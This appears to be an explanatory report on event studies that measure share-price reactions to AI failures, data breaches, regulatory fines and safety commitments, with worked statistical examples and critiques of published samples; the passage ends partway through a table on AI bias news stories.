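# Event-study evidence on how stock markets react to AI failures and safety commitments

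## What is an event study, and what can a share-price reaction tell us?

An event study is a statistical method for estimating how news affected a company's value from how its share price moved around the day the news arrived. According to the textbook chapter *Event Studies*, Dolley ran the first one in 1933, and Fama and colleagues gave the method its general form in a 1969 paper on stock splits. Management researchers later adopted it to judge executives' decisions, and marketing researchers have since used it to study celebrity endorsements, product recalls and data breaches.

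More recently, researchers have applied the method to artificial intelligence. Some study AI incidents, events in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. Others study safety commitments, public promises by a company to limit, test, delay or oversee its AI systems in order to reduce harm. If investors lower a company's share price enough after failures, or raise it when the company takes precautions, the company has a financial reason to fund alignment work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. If investors do neither, funding for that work will depend on some other motive or on regulation.

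### Why a share price moves on news

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Its price depends on the profits investors expect and the yearly return they require for waiting and bearing risk. In the simplest case, where a company earns the same profit every year forever, its value is that profit divided by the required return. For example, a company that earns $10 billion a year is worth $200 billion if its investors require a 5% return.

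News can change a company's expected profit or the return investors require. Suppose this company's value falls by 2%, or $4 billion. The cause could be a one-off fine of $4 billion, or a permanent loss of $200 million a year in profit as customers leave. It could also be a rise in the required return from 5% to about 5.1%, with no change in expected profit, because investors now see the company as riskier. We cannot tell from the share price alone which of these happened, but the difference matters for safety spending. A company pays a fine once, whereas a higher required return raises its cost of capital, the return it must offer to finance anything it builds afterwards.

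Event studies rest on the premise that, if investors are rational, prices immediately reflect an event's effect (MacKinlay, 1997, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*). A researcher can then estimate the effect from a few days of prices instead of waiting years for the company's accounts. The premise does not have to hold perfectly, and most studies assume only that prices reflect public information quickly. If news leaks early or prices adjust slowly, the researcher can measure over more days, but the result will include more unrelated price movement.

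### The market model

Most of a share's daily movement has nothing to do with any particular piece of news about the company. Interest rates change, or the whole market has a bad day. The researcher therefore needs an estimate of what the share would have done without the news, and the usual tool is the market model:

R = a + b × Rm + error

R is the share's return on a given day, and Rm is the return of a broad market index that day. The constant a is the share's average daily drift, and b is its sensitivity to the market, so a share with a b of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. The researcher estimates a and b by regression over an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event. *Event Studies* lists windows used in published studies, including 250 days ending 45 days before the event and 90 trading days ending six days before it. The gap between the window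 and the event keeps the effects of leaks and rumours out of the estimates.

The abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the model's prediction from the actual return:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over the event window, the days around the news. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. For example, CAR[−1,+1] covers the day before the news, the day of the news and the day after. A short window excludes unrelated news but can miss a leak or a slow reaction. For a group of companies, the researcher averages their CARs.

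The basic test of whether an average differs from zero is the t-statistic:

t = average CAR ÷ standard error of that average

The standard error measures how far ordinary share-price noise would typically move the average from the true value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when t is beyond roughly ±1.96, because noise alone would produce a value that large only about one time in twenty.

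Some researchers use a simpler benchmark, either setting a to zero and b to one, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's, or subtracting the share's own average past return. Other models add factors such as company size. The choice seldom matters much over two or three days, but it can matter a great deal over months because small daily prediction errors accumulate.

### A worked example

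A hypothetical company is worth $200 billion at Monday's close. On Tuesday a newspaper reports that its AI system has been giving customers dangerous advice, and the share falls 3% while the market falls 1%. A regression of the share's daily returns on the market's over the previous year gave an intercept (a) of 0 and a slope (b) of 1. The share's daily abnormal returns in that year had a standard deviation of 1.5%.

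The model predicts a return of 0 + 1 × (−1%) = −1%. The abnormal return is −3% − (−1%) = −2%. Shareholders lost $6 billion on Tuesday. The market's fall accounts for $2 billion of that, and the remaining $4 billion is the abnormal loss.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 × 1.5%, or about 2.9 percentage points, on each side of the estimate. The interval for the abnormal return runs from −4.9% to +0.9%, which in dollars is a loss of $9.9 billion to a gain of $1.9 billion. The t-statistic is −2 ÷ 1.5 = −1.33, short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A headline that the report "wiped $4 billion off the company" would be arithmetically correct, but the evidence is also compatible with no loss to shareholders or a loss of nearly $10 billion.

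The estimate also depends on b, the share's sensitivity to the market. If b had been 1.5, the model would have predicted a fall of 1.5%, and the abnormal loss would have been $3 billion.

Now widen the window to three days:

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (−1) | +0.5% | +0.5% | +0.2% | −0.3% |
| Tuesday (0) | −1.0% | −1.0% | −3.0% | −2.0% |
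| Wednesday (+1) | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +0.5% |
| CAR[−1,+1] | | | | −1.8% |

The loss shrinks to 1.8%, or $3.6 billion, because the share recovered a little on Wednesday. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so it rises to 1.5% × √3 = 2.6%, and the interval runs from −6.9% to +3.3%.

A single case of this size rarely settles anything, so event studies pool many cases. If a hundred companies suffered unrelated events of the same kind, the margin of error on the average one-day return would shrink tenfold, to about 0.3 points. This calculation fails when many of the events fall on the same days, because they are then not independent. Data-breach researchers have had to correct for this problem.

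Real returns can be much noisier than the invented company's. *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2020) reports a standard deviation of 6.6% for the three-day CAR across 28,710 acquisition announcements by listed American companies. At that level, a study of 100 events has a margin of about ±1.3 points, so an average loss of 1% would not be statistically significant. A study would need about 340 events to have a four-in-five chance of detecting such a loss. Many of the acquirers were small companies, whose shares swing more than those of a large technology firm, so these figures are a pessimistic guide for AI. Still, if a study of a few dozen AI incidents finds "no significant reaction", the sample may only have been too small to detect one.

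Event studies also struggle to detect losses that are small relative to a company's value. For a company worth $2 trillion, a daily standard deviation of 1.5% is $30 billion. An AI incident that cost the company $1 billion in fines and lost customers would lower its share price by 0.05%, and no event study of that company alone would detect it.

### What the number leaves out

An abnormal return measures a change in wealth for the company's shareholders. Harm to other people, which economists call an externality, counts only to the extent that the company will lose money from it, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or new rules. If a chatbot's advice injures users who neither sue nor cancel their subscriptions, the correct abnormal return is zero, however serious the injuries. This is a large omission for AI because the harms that most worry safety researchers would fall mainly on people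 who own no shares in the developer.

A share-price reaction also leaves out whatever investors already expected. Suppose they had put a 40% chance on a failure that would cost the company $10 billion. The share price already includes $4 billion of that loss, so when the failure happens, the company's market value falls by only the remaining $6 billion. A company with a reputation for carelessness may therefore suffer a smaller fall than a careful one after an identical incident, because investors are less surprised. Likewise, a safety commitment that everyone saw coming will produce no jump on the day, even if investors value it.

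A three-day window also misses later reversals, so it records the whole initial loss even if the share price recovers within a month. Following the share for longer would show a recovery, but it also increases the margin of error. For the invented company, abnormal returns over sixty trading days carry a margin of about ±23%, or $46 billion, which is too wide to detect a $4 billion effect. Kothari and Warner, in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, judge short-horizon methods "quite reliable" and see serious limitations in long-horizon ones. Claims that a loss lasted, or that it vanished, are therefore weaker than claims about the first few days.

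The market model removes movements of the whole market, but not the effect of other news about the same company. If the invented firm had published poor quarterly results on Tuesday morning, the 2% would reflect both pieces of news. *Event Studies* sets three conditions for reading an abnormal return as the effect of an event: researchers know the date precisely and nobody anticipated the news, no other news overlaps the window, and the model of expected returns is right. Journalists' investigations into AI systems often fail the first condition, because the story leaks out in instalments. News that affects the whole industry at once is a different problem, because the benchmark moves with the company.

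### Price reaction and value created

Even a clean, precisely measured abnormal return shows only how investors reacted, and they can be wrong. Mergers are the best place to check this, because researchers can compare the share-price reaction on the day of the announcement with how the deal turned out. In the top finance journals, 92% of studies that measure value creation in acquisitions use the cumulative abnormal return (CAR). In a paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2026, Ben-David and colleagues tested whether the CAR is a reliable measure of that value.

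Their sample holds 47,543 acquisitions that listed American companies announced between 1980 and 2018. They computed the acquirer's CAR for each deal over three and eleven days, using a market model fitted on trading days 361 to 61 before the announcement. For 6,128 deals, they could then establish whether the acquirer had written down the value of the purchased business within five years, an admission that it had paid too much. For larger groups of deals, they measured whether the acquirer's profits relative to its assets were higher than predicted from its past and its industry, and whether the companies completed the deal.

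The correlations between the CAR and these outcomes ranged from −0.01 to 0.02. The outcomes correlated with one another at 0.13 to 0.67, so they seem to capture something real about a deal's success. In an earlier draft, Ben-David and colleagues reported that the CAR explained at most 0.2% of the variation in any outcome.

Two of the paper's results count against the idea that CARs correlate poorly with outcomes only because each one is noisy, and that averages over many deals would still be informative. First, a simple model using facts known on the day, such as the form of payment and the relative size of the target, predicted outcomes reasonably well, but CARs did not track even those predictions. Second, when the researchers sorted deals into 16 types and averaged the CARs within each, the type with the highest average CAR had the worst outcomes.

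Their explanation is that an announcement carries news about the buyer as well as the deal. Ben-David gives an example in a summary also titled *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*. Microsoft's shares rose 2.42% around its $68 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and 2.25% around its $160 million purchase of CyberX. Investors were more plausibly revising their view of Microsoft than judging that the CyberX purchase had created $33.5 billion of value, which is what the second figure means if taken literally. Over the whole sample, the dollar size of the reaction moved with the buyer's size 6 to 13 times more strongly than with the size of the deal.

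Nobody has run the same test on safety announcements, so how far this applies to AI is a matter of judgement. The parallel looks close for safety commitments, because companies also choose to make them in response to something. A developer that postpones a model may be acting prudently, or it may be revealing that the model did badly in tests or that a rival has pulled ahead. Investors react to all these possibilities together, so a price rise after a safety commitment is poor evidence that the commitment will prevent harm or even that it will pay for itself.

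For AI incidents the parallel is looser, since the company did not choose the event. The same paper also has some evidence that prices respond to bad news about past losses. Acquirers' shares fell by 2.8% on average when their earnings announcements included a write-down, though some of that fall presumably reflects other bad news in the same announcements. Still, it is reasonable to trust a price reaction more as a measure of how investors view a known failure than as a forecast of whether a precaution will work.

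### Which AI developers have shares to study

An event study requires a share price, and until 2026 several of the leading AI developers had none. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have traded publicly for years, but AI is one of several businesses at each company. Researchers studying OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI had to use a listed proxy, a publicly traded company whose shares stand in for a private lab.

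Two of those three labs are now publicly traded, one directly and one as part of a larger company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT, after offering its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of SpaceX. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026), and went public on 12 June under the symbol SPCX. *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut* (Popa, 2026) reports that the offering valued SpaceX at just under $1.8 trillion. SpaceX's share price mainly reflects its rocket, satellite internet and AI businesses, so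 it is an imperfect gauge of news about Grok.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, remains private. It filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026 and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Researchers can use the shares of its big investors, chiefly Microsoft and the Japanese group SoftBank, and of suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia as proxies. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in June on a report that OpenAI might delay its listing, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). That is a raw intraday fall, not adjusted with a market model, and the news concerned money rather than safety. Still, it suggests that a proxy's shares can respond strongly when the lab makes up a large part of the proxy's value; SoftBank expected to hold about $65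 billion of OpenAI by October.

The more diversified an investor in an AI lab is, the less its share price reflects news about the lab. If a company worth $3 trillion holds a $100 billion stake in a lab, and the lab loses a tenth of its value overnight, the company's shares should fall by 0.33%, which is well within normal daily variation. Suppliers' share prices are even harder to interpret, because a safety failure at one lab may send customers to another that buys the same chips. If the share price of an investor or supplier barely moves, that is therefore weak evidence that the stock market ignored the news.

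Anthropic's listing removes this problem for one lab, but the standard method cannot yet be applied to its shares. By 4 December 2026 they had traded on eleven days. A researcher who wanted even 100 days of ordinary trading to estimate a and b would have to wait until about mid-April 2027. Until then, the practical choice is to subtract the market's return, which is a cruder benchmark. SpaceX has about 120 trading days of history, just enough for the shorter estimation windows. The existing research on AI incidents and safety commitments therefore relies almost entirely on large, diversified companies and on proxies.

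## What do data-breach studies show, and why do they disagree?

Researchers have published event studies of data breaches since at least 2003, longer than for any AI failure, and their samples now include hundreds of incidents. A breach resembles many AI incidents because a company's software fails and much of the harm falls on customers, who may or may not make the company pay for it. But an outside attacker usually causes a breach, so investors may blame the company less than for an AI failure.

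*How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) reviews two decades of conflicting results. Some researchers report large losses, including a 2003 estimate of 2.7% in one day and 4.7% over three days. Others find no reliable reaction, and a few find that share prices rise.

### The average loss in a large sample

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, used one of the larger samples, with 776 news reports of cyberattacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. They estimated each share's normal return from the 250 trading days ending 50 days before the news. Their three-factor model adds two predictors to the market model, the return on small companies' shares relative to large companies' shares and the return on cheap shares relative to expensive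 ones.

| Event window | Average CAR | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the news | −0.15% | ±0.14 points |
| [−1,+1] | −0.30% | ±0.27 points |
| [−2,+2] | −0.36% | ±0.38 points |
| [−5,+5] | −0.39% | ±0.50 points |
| [−10,+10] | −0.19% | ±0.65 points |

The three-day loss has a t-statistic of −2.22, and its 95% interval runs from 0.04% to 0.57%. Statistical significance weakens in the longer windows, but this doesn't show that prices recovered. The 11-day estimate is larger than the three-day one but has a wider margin of error. Over 21 days the margin is about ±0.65 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both a full recovery and a loss more than twice the three-day figure.

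The paper's headline result is an average loss of $309.33 million on the day of the news. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali multiplied the 0.15% loss by the companies' average market value of $206 billion, which gives the right answer only if large and small companies lose the same percentage. Their own results suggest that smaller companies lose a larger percentage. When prominent media covered an attack, the smaller companies in the sample lost 0.79% over three days (t = −2.72) and the larger ones lost 0.06% (t = −0.42). The largest companies dominate the $206 billion average, so the average loss in dollars is probably much smaller than the paper reports. This difference also matters for AI, because several leading listed developers are among the largest companies in the world.

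### Two corrections to the margin of error

In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion about the same years (first circulated as Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*). They filtered 106,248 cybercrime headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies each worth at least $300 million. The average three-day CAR was −0.89%, and the implied losses totalled $277 billion. The mean loss was about $1.7 billion per incident, but the median was $123 million, so a minority of incidents account for most of the total.

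Neither the average nor the total is distinguishable from zero after two corrections to the standard error.

Event-induced variance is the extra scatter in returns that the news causes. The ordinary test estimates noise from quiet days, but around a breach, investors disagree about how bad it is, and companies' returns spread out more than usual. Suppose four companies suffer breaches, and each one's three-day return normally has a standard deviation of 1%. Their CARs are −5%, −3%, −1% and +1%, which average −2%.

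- The ordinary standard error is 1% ÷ √4 = 0.5%, so t = −2 ÷ 0.5 = −4.
- The four CARs actually have a standard deviation of 2.6%. Using that figure, the standard error is 2.6% ÷ √4 = 1.3%, and t = −2 ÷ 1.3 = −1.5.

Both calculations give the same average loss, but the second gives much weaker evidence that breaches in general cause losses. Some shares are always more volatile than others, so researchers first divide each company's abnormal return by the normal standard deviation of its returns, then measure the spread of these scaled returns across companies.

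The other correction deals with cross-correlation, the tendency of different companies' abnormal returns to move together. Averaging reduces noise because one company's bad luck offsets another's good luck, and this works less well if their luck is shared. With n companies and an average correlation of r between them, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 100 companies with an average correlation of only 0.03, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 99 × 0.03), or about 2. The 100 companies then provide about as much information as 25 independent ones, and a t-statistic of −3 becomes −1.5.

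Maréchal and colleagues applied these corrections to several versions of their estimate. The version without a market benchmark subtracts only each share's own average return. The smaller sample contains 126 incidents at 48 companies with complete trading records.

| Benchmark and sample | Average CAR | Ordinary t | Corrected for correlation | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No market benchmark, 167 incidents | −0.89% | −1.95 | not reported | −0.16 |
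| Three-factor model, 167 incidents | −0.74% | −1.86 | not reported | −0.70 |
| Three-factor model, 126 incidents | −0.84% | −2.58 | −2.10 | −1.23 |

The paper describes the uncorrected results as significant "well below the 1% level", but most were borderline even before correction. The −0.89% figure is the least informative of the three because it uses no market benchmark, so each share's return still includes the movement of the whole market. This makes the returns strongly correlated with one another, which makes the correction severe.

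In the last row, correcting for correlation alone leaves t at −2.10, which is still significant. Also allowing for event-induced variance brings t to −1.23, which implies that scaled returns were about 1.7 times as variable around a breach as on ordinary days.

The correlation correction is arguably too harsh here, because its formula assumes that all the returns come from the same days. Maréchal and colleagues measured how companies' returns moved together day by day, found an average correlation of 0.012, and applied it to incidents spread over almost nine years. The abnormal returns of one company in 2015 and another in 2019 should be nearly independent. But removing the correction would not restore significance. It divides the t-statistic by 1.25 if n is the 48 companies and by 1.58 if n is the 126 incidents, so without it the t-statistic would be between about −1.5 and −1.9.

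The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Using the same three-factor model, both estimate a small average loss, 0.30% in one and 0.74% in the other, and their margins of error overlap. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's t-statistic matches what the spread of their 776 CARs implies, so it already accounts for event-induced variance. But it treats all 776 reports as independent, and an average correlation of just 0.0004 across all pairs would be enough to push their three-day result below the significance threshold. The strongest conclusion these two samples support is that there was probably an average loss, of well under 1%.

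### Which breaches cost shareholders more

An average near zero could hide large losses from a few kinds of breach. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found a substantial loss when attackers took personal financial information, such as credit card or social security numbers. In a 2020 presentation of the paper, Kamiya and colleagues reported that companies lost 1.09% over three days in 118 such attacks and 0.23% in 47 others. Only the first loss is statistically significant, and the difference between the two is not. Over five days, the difference is borderline significant. It is significant at the 5% level in several regressions that control for company size and other characteristics. In the main estimate, losing financial information adds 1.8 percentage points to the loss.

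Maréchal and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a loss of about 1.3% after data breaches and no detectable effect from ransomware, which locks a company out of its own systems. They also report a 5.2% loss for health companies, but that estimate is not significant in their main regression. The extra loss when a health company suffers a data breach ranges from 0.3% to 7.1% depending on the estimation method. The paper tests more than twenty subgroups and gives only ordinary t-statistics for them, so one or two should look significant by chance.

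Other proposed explanations do not replicate well. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a three-day loss of 0.79% after a company's first attack and 0.14% after later ones, which makes sense if investors already expect trouble from a company with a bad record. But Kamiya and colleagues found that a repeated attack within a year added 2.5 percentage points to the loss. The effect of precautions is also unsettled. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's larger study, companies with strong data-privacy policies lost about 1.5 points more than others, perhaps because the breach was a bigger surprise. In Kamiya and colleagues' study, companies whose boards had paid attention to risk management lost 4 points less, but that result is significant only at the 10% level.

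Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's study is weak evidence that share prices fall in proportion to the harm companies cause. It reports a 0.50% loss on the day of the news for the more severe attacks, against 0.14% for the rest. But only 18 attacks were in the severe group, and over three days the companies in that group lost slightly less than the others.

The loss in market value can also exceed the company's direct costs. For 21 attacks with known costs, Kamiya and colleagues found that investigations, repairs, lawsuits and fines explained only about 7% of a $24 billion fall in market value. They attribute the rest to lost reputation and to investors learning that the company was more exposed than they had thought. The comparison exaggerates the gap because they included only attacks with negative abnormal returns. Some of those shares fell for unrelated reasons, and the selection leaves out the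 rises that would have offset those falls.

Still, other evidence suggests that investors learn something about future risk. Competitors' shares fell by an average of 0.37% over three days, although the competitors had not been attacked. Credit ratings of companies that lost financial information dropped by about a third of a notch relative to those of similar companies, which would make borrowing somewhat more expensive.

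### Whether the losses last

*Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) followed 58 companies for up to five years after their first major breach. Over windows of a few days, the breached companies had abnormal losses averaging about 1.9%, while similar companies in the same industries had no significant loss. The two groups' market values did not differ significantly after one, three or five years. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno that instead found a loss of 3.5% over the year after a breach.

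Neither result is conclusive, because returns over long windows are noisy. A sample of 58 companies is too small to distinguish a complete recovery from a lasting loss of 2%. Tosun's finding is stronger evidence against a very large permanent loss than for a recovery.

### Cybersecurity as a priced risk

Investors may also penalise weak security before any breach, by demanding a higher return from exposed companies. Florackis, Louca and colleagues tested this in *Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), using the risk sections of American companies' annual reports. They identified companies that had suffered major attacks, then scored every other company by how closely its wording about cybersecurity matched what those companies had written before they were attacked. Companies with higher scores were more likely to be attacked later.

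They then sorted shares by score and compared later returns. The most exposed companies returned up to 8.3% a year more than the least exposed. If this difference is a risk premium (the extra expected return investors demand for holding a risky asset), exposed companies pay more for capital every year, and better security could pay for itself by reducing that cost.

Two more tests by Florackis and colleagues support this reading. The exposed shares did badly on days when internet searches about cybersecurity surged, as risky assets should when the risk materialises. They also fell around the disclosure in December 2020 that hackers had compromised SolarWinds, a software supplier to many companies and government agencies.

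The premium seems too large to be permanent, though. For a company with constant profits, raising the required return from 5% to 13.3% would cut its value by more than 60%. Some of the gap may have come from these companies' good luck between 2007 and 2018.

Later studies disagree. Maréchal and Monnet (2026), in *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia*, scored 7,079 companies by comparing their annual reports with a catalogue of hacking techniques. They also found higher returns for exposed companies, but their SolarWinds test was inconclusive. Liu and Makridis, in *Do Financial Markets Understand Cybersecurity*, scanned companies' networks for actual weaknesses, as a hacker would. Their measure also predicted breaches, but exposed companies underperformed by 0.33% a month.

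Both findings could be correct, because how much a company writes about cyber risk doesn't necessarily show how vulnerable it is. Investors may demand higher returns for risks they read about and overlook the ones they would have to find themselves. If so, a company could lower its cost of capital by writing less about its weaknesses, and the premium would give it little incentive to fix them.

### Security spending afterwards

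Companies appear to spend more after a breach. Mutallimov and colleagues matched 338 attacked companies with similar ones in the same industries and compared their quarterly accounts. Two quarters after the attack, overheads were about 7.1% higher than they would otherwise have been, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 12.8%. The central estimate is equivalent to about $35 million for a company with quarterly overheads of $500 million. The recorded value of equipment and buildings was also about 4.4% higher in that quarter, which suggests that companies spent more on them too.

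Overheads include lawyers and public relations as well as security staff, so the figures do not measure security spending alone. Companies took on more debt or other liabilities and invested more after data breaches, whereas after ransomware attacks their operating income fell without a comparable rise in investment.

Changes inside companies support the same conclusion. Kamiya and colleagues found that in the three years after companies lost financial information, their boards were 19 percentage points more likely than those of similar companies to monitor company-wide risks. Their chief executives also received less of their pay in stock options, which reward risk-taking, and more in restricted shares.

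None of this research shows that the fall in the share price caused the spending. A breached company has to repair its systems whatever investors think, and regulators or customers may insist on improvements. These are also reasons to expect more safety spending after an AI failure, even if the share price doesn't move.

### Consequences for smaller AI samples

The three-day CARs in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's study have a standard deviation of 3.8%. If AI incidents are similarly noisy, a study of 40 of them has a margin of error of about ±1.2 percentage points. If the true average loss were 0.3%, like the one in the larger breach sample, such a study would almost always find no significant reaction. It would need about 1,260 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting a loss that small, or about 180 if the true loss were 0.8%.

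Small samples also exaggerate the losses they do detect. With 40 incidents, an average loss must exceed 1.2% to count as significant, which is four times the loss in the larger breach sample. If researchers mostly publish significant results, readers will see the overestimates and miss the rest. This may partly explain why some early breach studies reported such large losses.

*Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, a recent study by Ostertág and Stanek, shows how much a few companies can affect an average. Share prices fell by an average of 3.09% in the five days after 48 official disclosures of cyber incidents. The average fall was 21% for four industrial-sector disclosures and 1.4% for the other 44. Two companies in the full sample were heading for bankruptcy, one of them with unrelated business problems.

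Both corrections from Maréchal and colleagues also apply to AI. Event-induced variance is a problem in samples of any size, and it may be worse for AI because investors have less experience of what an incident costs. Correlation matters most when one piece of news affects several companies. If ten AI companies' shares react on the same day and their abnormal returns have an average correlation of 0.3, the ten reactions provide about as much information as three independent ones.

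## Do share prices fall after AI failures?

Share prices probably fall after AI failures, but there is much less evidence for this than for data breaches. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) ran what they describe as the first event study of AI service failures, covering 120 cases at listed companies. They found that the failures lowered the companies' value on average. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures had a stronger effect than earlier ones.

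Three other studies cover five financial companies, 31 fines and three news stories, respectively. One reports a very large loss and the other two report no consistent reaction, but samples this small can easily produce either result.

### The smallest loss a study could detect

Suppose each share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, and 120 companies suffer independent failures. The standard error of their average one-day abnormal return is 2% ÷ √120 = 0.18%. The average must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.36%, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 failures, the standard error is 0.45% and the threshold is 0.88%.

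A study would miss a true loss equal to the threshold half the time, because noise would push half of all estimates below the threshold. The true loss must be about 2.8 standard errors for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Independent failures | Smallest significant one-day average | True one-day loss with a four-in-five chance of detection | Smallest significant three-day average |
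|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.36% | 0.51% | 0.62% |
| 20 | 0.88% | 1.25% | 1.52% |
| 5 | 1.75% | 2.50% | 3.04% |

These thresholds rest on optimistic assumptions. If the 120 returns had an average correlation of just 0.01, the one-day threshold would rise from 0.36% to 0.53%. If instead returns were 1.7 times as variable around a failure as on ordinary days, as they seem to be around data breaches, the threshold would rise from 0.36% to 0.61%.

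The larger breach sample had an average loss of 0.30% over three days. If AI failures caused the same average loss, a study of 120 of them would detect it only about one time in six. So if the average loss that Song and colleagues found is statistically significant, either AI failures cost shareholders more than breaches do, or their sample happened to include some unusually bad cases.

### A 21% loss at five financial companies

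The largest published estimate comes from *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024), which found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04% across five American banks and financial services firms. It also found that losses spread to the rest of the financial industry, which lost 0.13% over three days.

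Ordinary share-price noise cannot explain a 21% loss. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the average three-day CAR of five unaffected companies would be within about 3 percentage points of zero 95% of the time. But this shows only that something unusual happened to these shares. To conclude that AI incidents in general cause such losses, we need to know how much the five losses differed from one another.

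For example, suppose two of the companies fell by 50% and the other three by a little under 2% each. The average would be −21%, with a standard deviation of 26%. The standard error would be 26% ÷ √5 = 12%, and the t-statistic would be −1.8. With only five observations, the threshold for significance is 2.78 instead of 1.96, because the researcher estimates the spread from the same five numbers. The 95% interval would run from a loss of 54% to a gain of 12%. The average would be significant if all five companies had lost between 15% and 27%, but it would be hard to explain how an AI incident had cost each of them about a fifth of its value.

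The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. It is about 19 times the three-day loss that Kamiya and colleagues found after attackers stole personal financial information. Durongkadej and colleagues found that the affected companies had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flows than companies without incidents. The incidents may have contributed to these problems, but companies in financial trouble also suffer large share-price falls for other reasons.

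Even the much smaller industry-wide figure is hard to distinguish from zero. If an index of financial shares has daily abnormal returns with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the average over five separate three-day windows would have a margin of error of about ±0.8 percentage points, six times the reported loss. Including hundreds of banks does not help much, because the windows cover the same few days for every bank and bank shares tend to move together.

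Five companies are therefore too few to support a general estimate of 21%. The study is stronger evidence that some financial companies' shares fell sharply around the time of their AI incidents than that AI incidents typically cause such falls.

### Fines and biased algorithms

In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) studied 31 fines that European regulators imposed between 2020 and 2022 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. They fitted a market model to the period from 250 to 50 trading days before each fine, then computed the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) from five days before the fine to five days after. Only three of the 31 CARs were significant, all losses: 8.9% at Google, 10.8% at the credit-reporting company Equifax and 13.4% at Amazon. The researchers conclude that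 investors do not react to AI misconduct and that some companies treat fines as a price worth paying.

The test was very likely to reach this conclusion, because a normal reaction would almost never be significant for a single company. If a company's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, its 11-day CAR must exceed about 13% in either direction to be significant. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues cite earlier research in which corporate misconduct typically costs shareholders 1–2%.

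Across all 31 fines in the paper, the average CAR is −2.1%, with a t-statistic of −1.7 and a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.4%. The average loss is at least as large as the usual market penalty for misconduct, but the confidence interval includes zero. The median loss is only 0.6%, so a few large falls account for most of the average. The observations are also not all independent, because the 31 fines fell on 23 companies, and two fines on the retailer Carrefour have the same date and the same CAR.

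The sample may also have little to do with AI. Fines qualified if they were at least €450,000 and involved a listed company, whether or not the violation involved an AI system. British Airways' fine, for example, was for a 2018 data breach.

Some of the dates are a problem too. The paper dates Amazon's €746 million fine to 11 February 2022, but Luxembourg's regulator imposed it on 16 July 2021 and Amazon disclosed it two weeks later. So the largest of the three significant losses is probably not a reaction to the fine. Google's fine came on 11 March 2020, during the pandemic crash, when a market model fitted on calmer months is less reliable.

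Even when a study uses the right dates, investors often already expect the fine. They may have known about the investigation for months, and if the fine is smaller than they feared, the share price should rise.

Méndez-Suárez and colleagues also tested which fines were followed by worse reactions. The size of the fine made no significant difference. Each additional violation by the same company was associated with a CAR about 4 points higher (t = 3.15), which they interpret as investors becoming used to repeat offenders. Fines on subsidiaries were associated with CARs about 8 points lower (t = −2.86). But Meta is the only company with four violations, so the regression can't separate the effect of repeated violations from investors' view of Meta. Every American company in the sample is in the subsidiary group, so the regression also can't separate the effect of fining a subsidiary from other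 differences between American and European shares.

*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at the Wharton School, measured the average abnormal return of ten large American technology companies around each of three news stories about bias. In 2018 journalists reported that an Amazon recruiting tool had marked down women's CVs. In 2019 customers complained that the Apple Card offered women lower credit limits than men. In 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had written about the dangers of large language models.

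| Story | Day before and day of the news | Day of the news | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting tool | +0.12% | −0.68%* | +1.83%* |
| Apple Card | +0.70% | +0.30% | +0.05% |
| Google's dismissal of Gebru | −1.46%* | −1.21%* | +1.23% |

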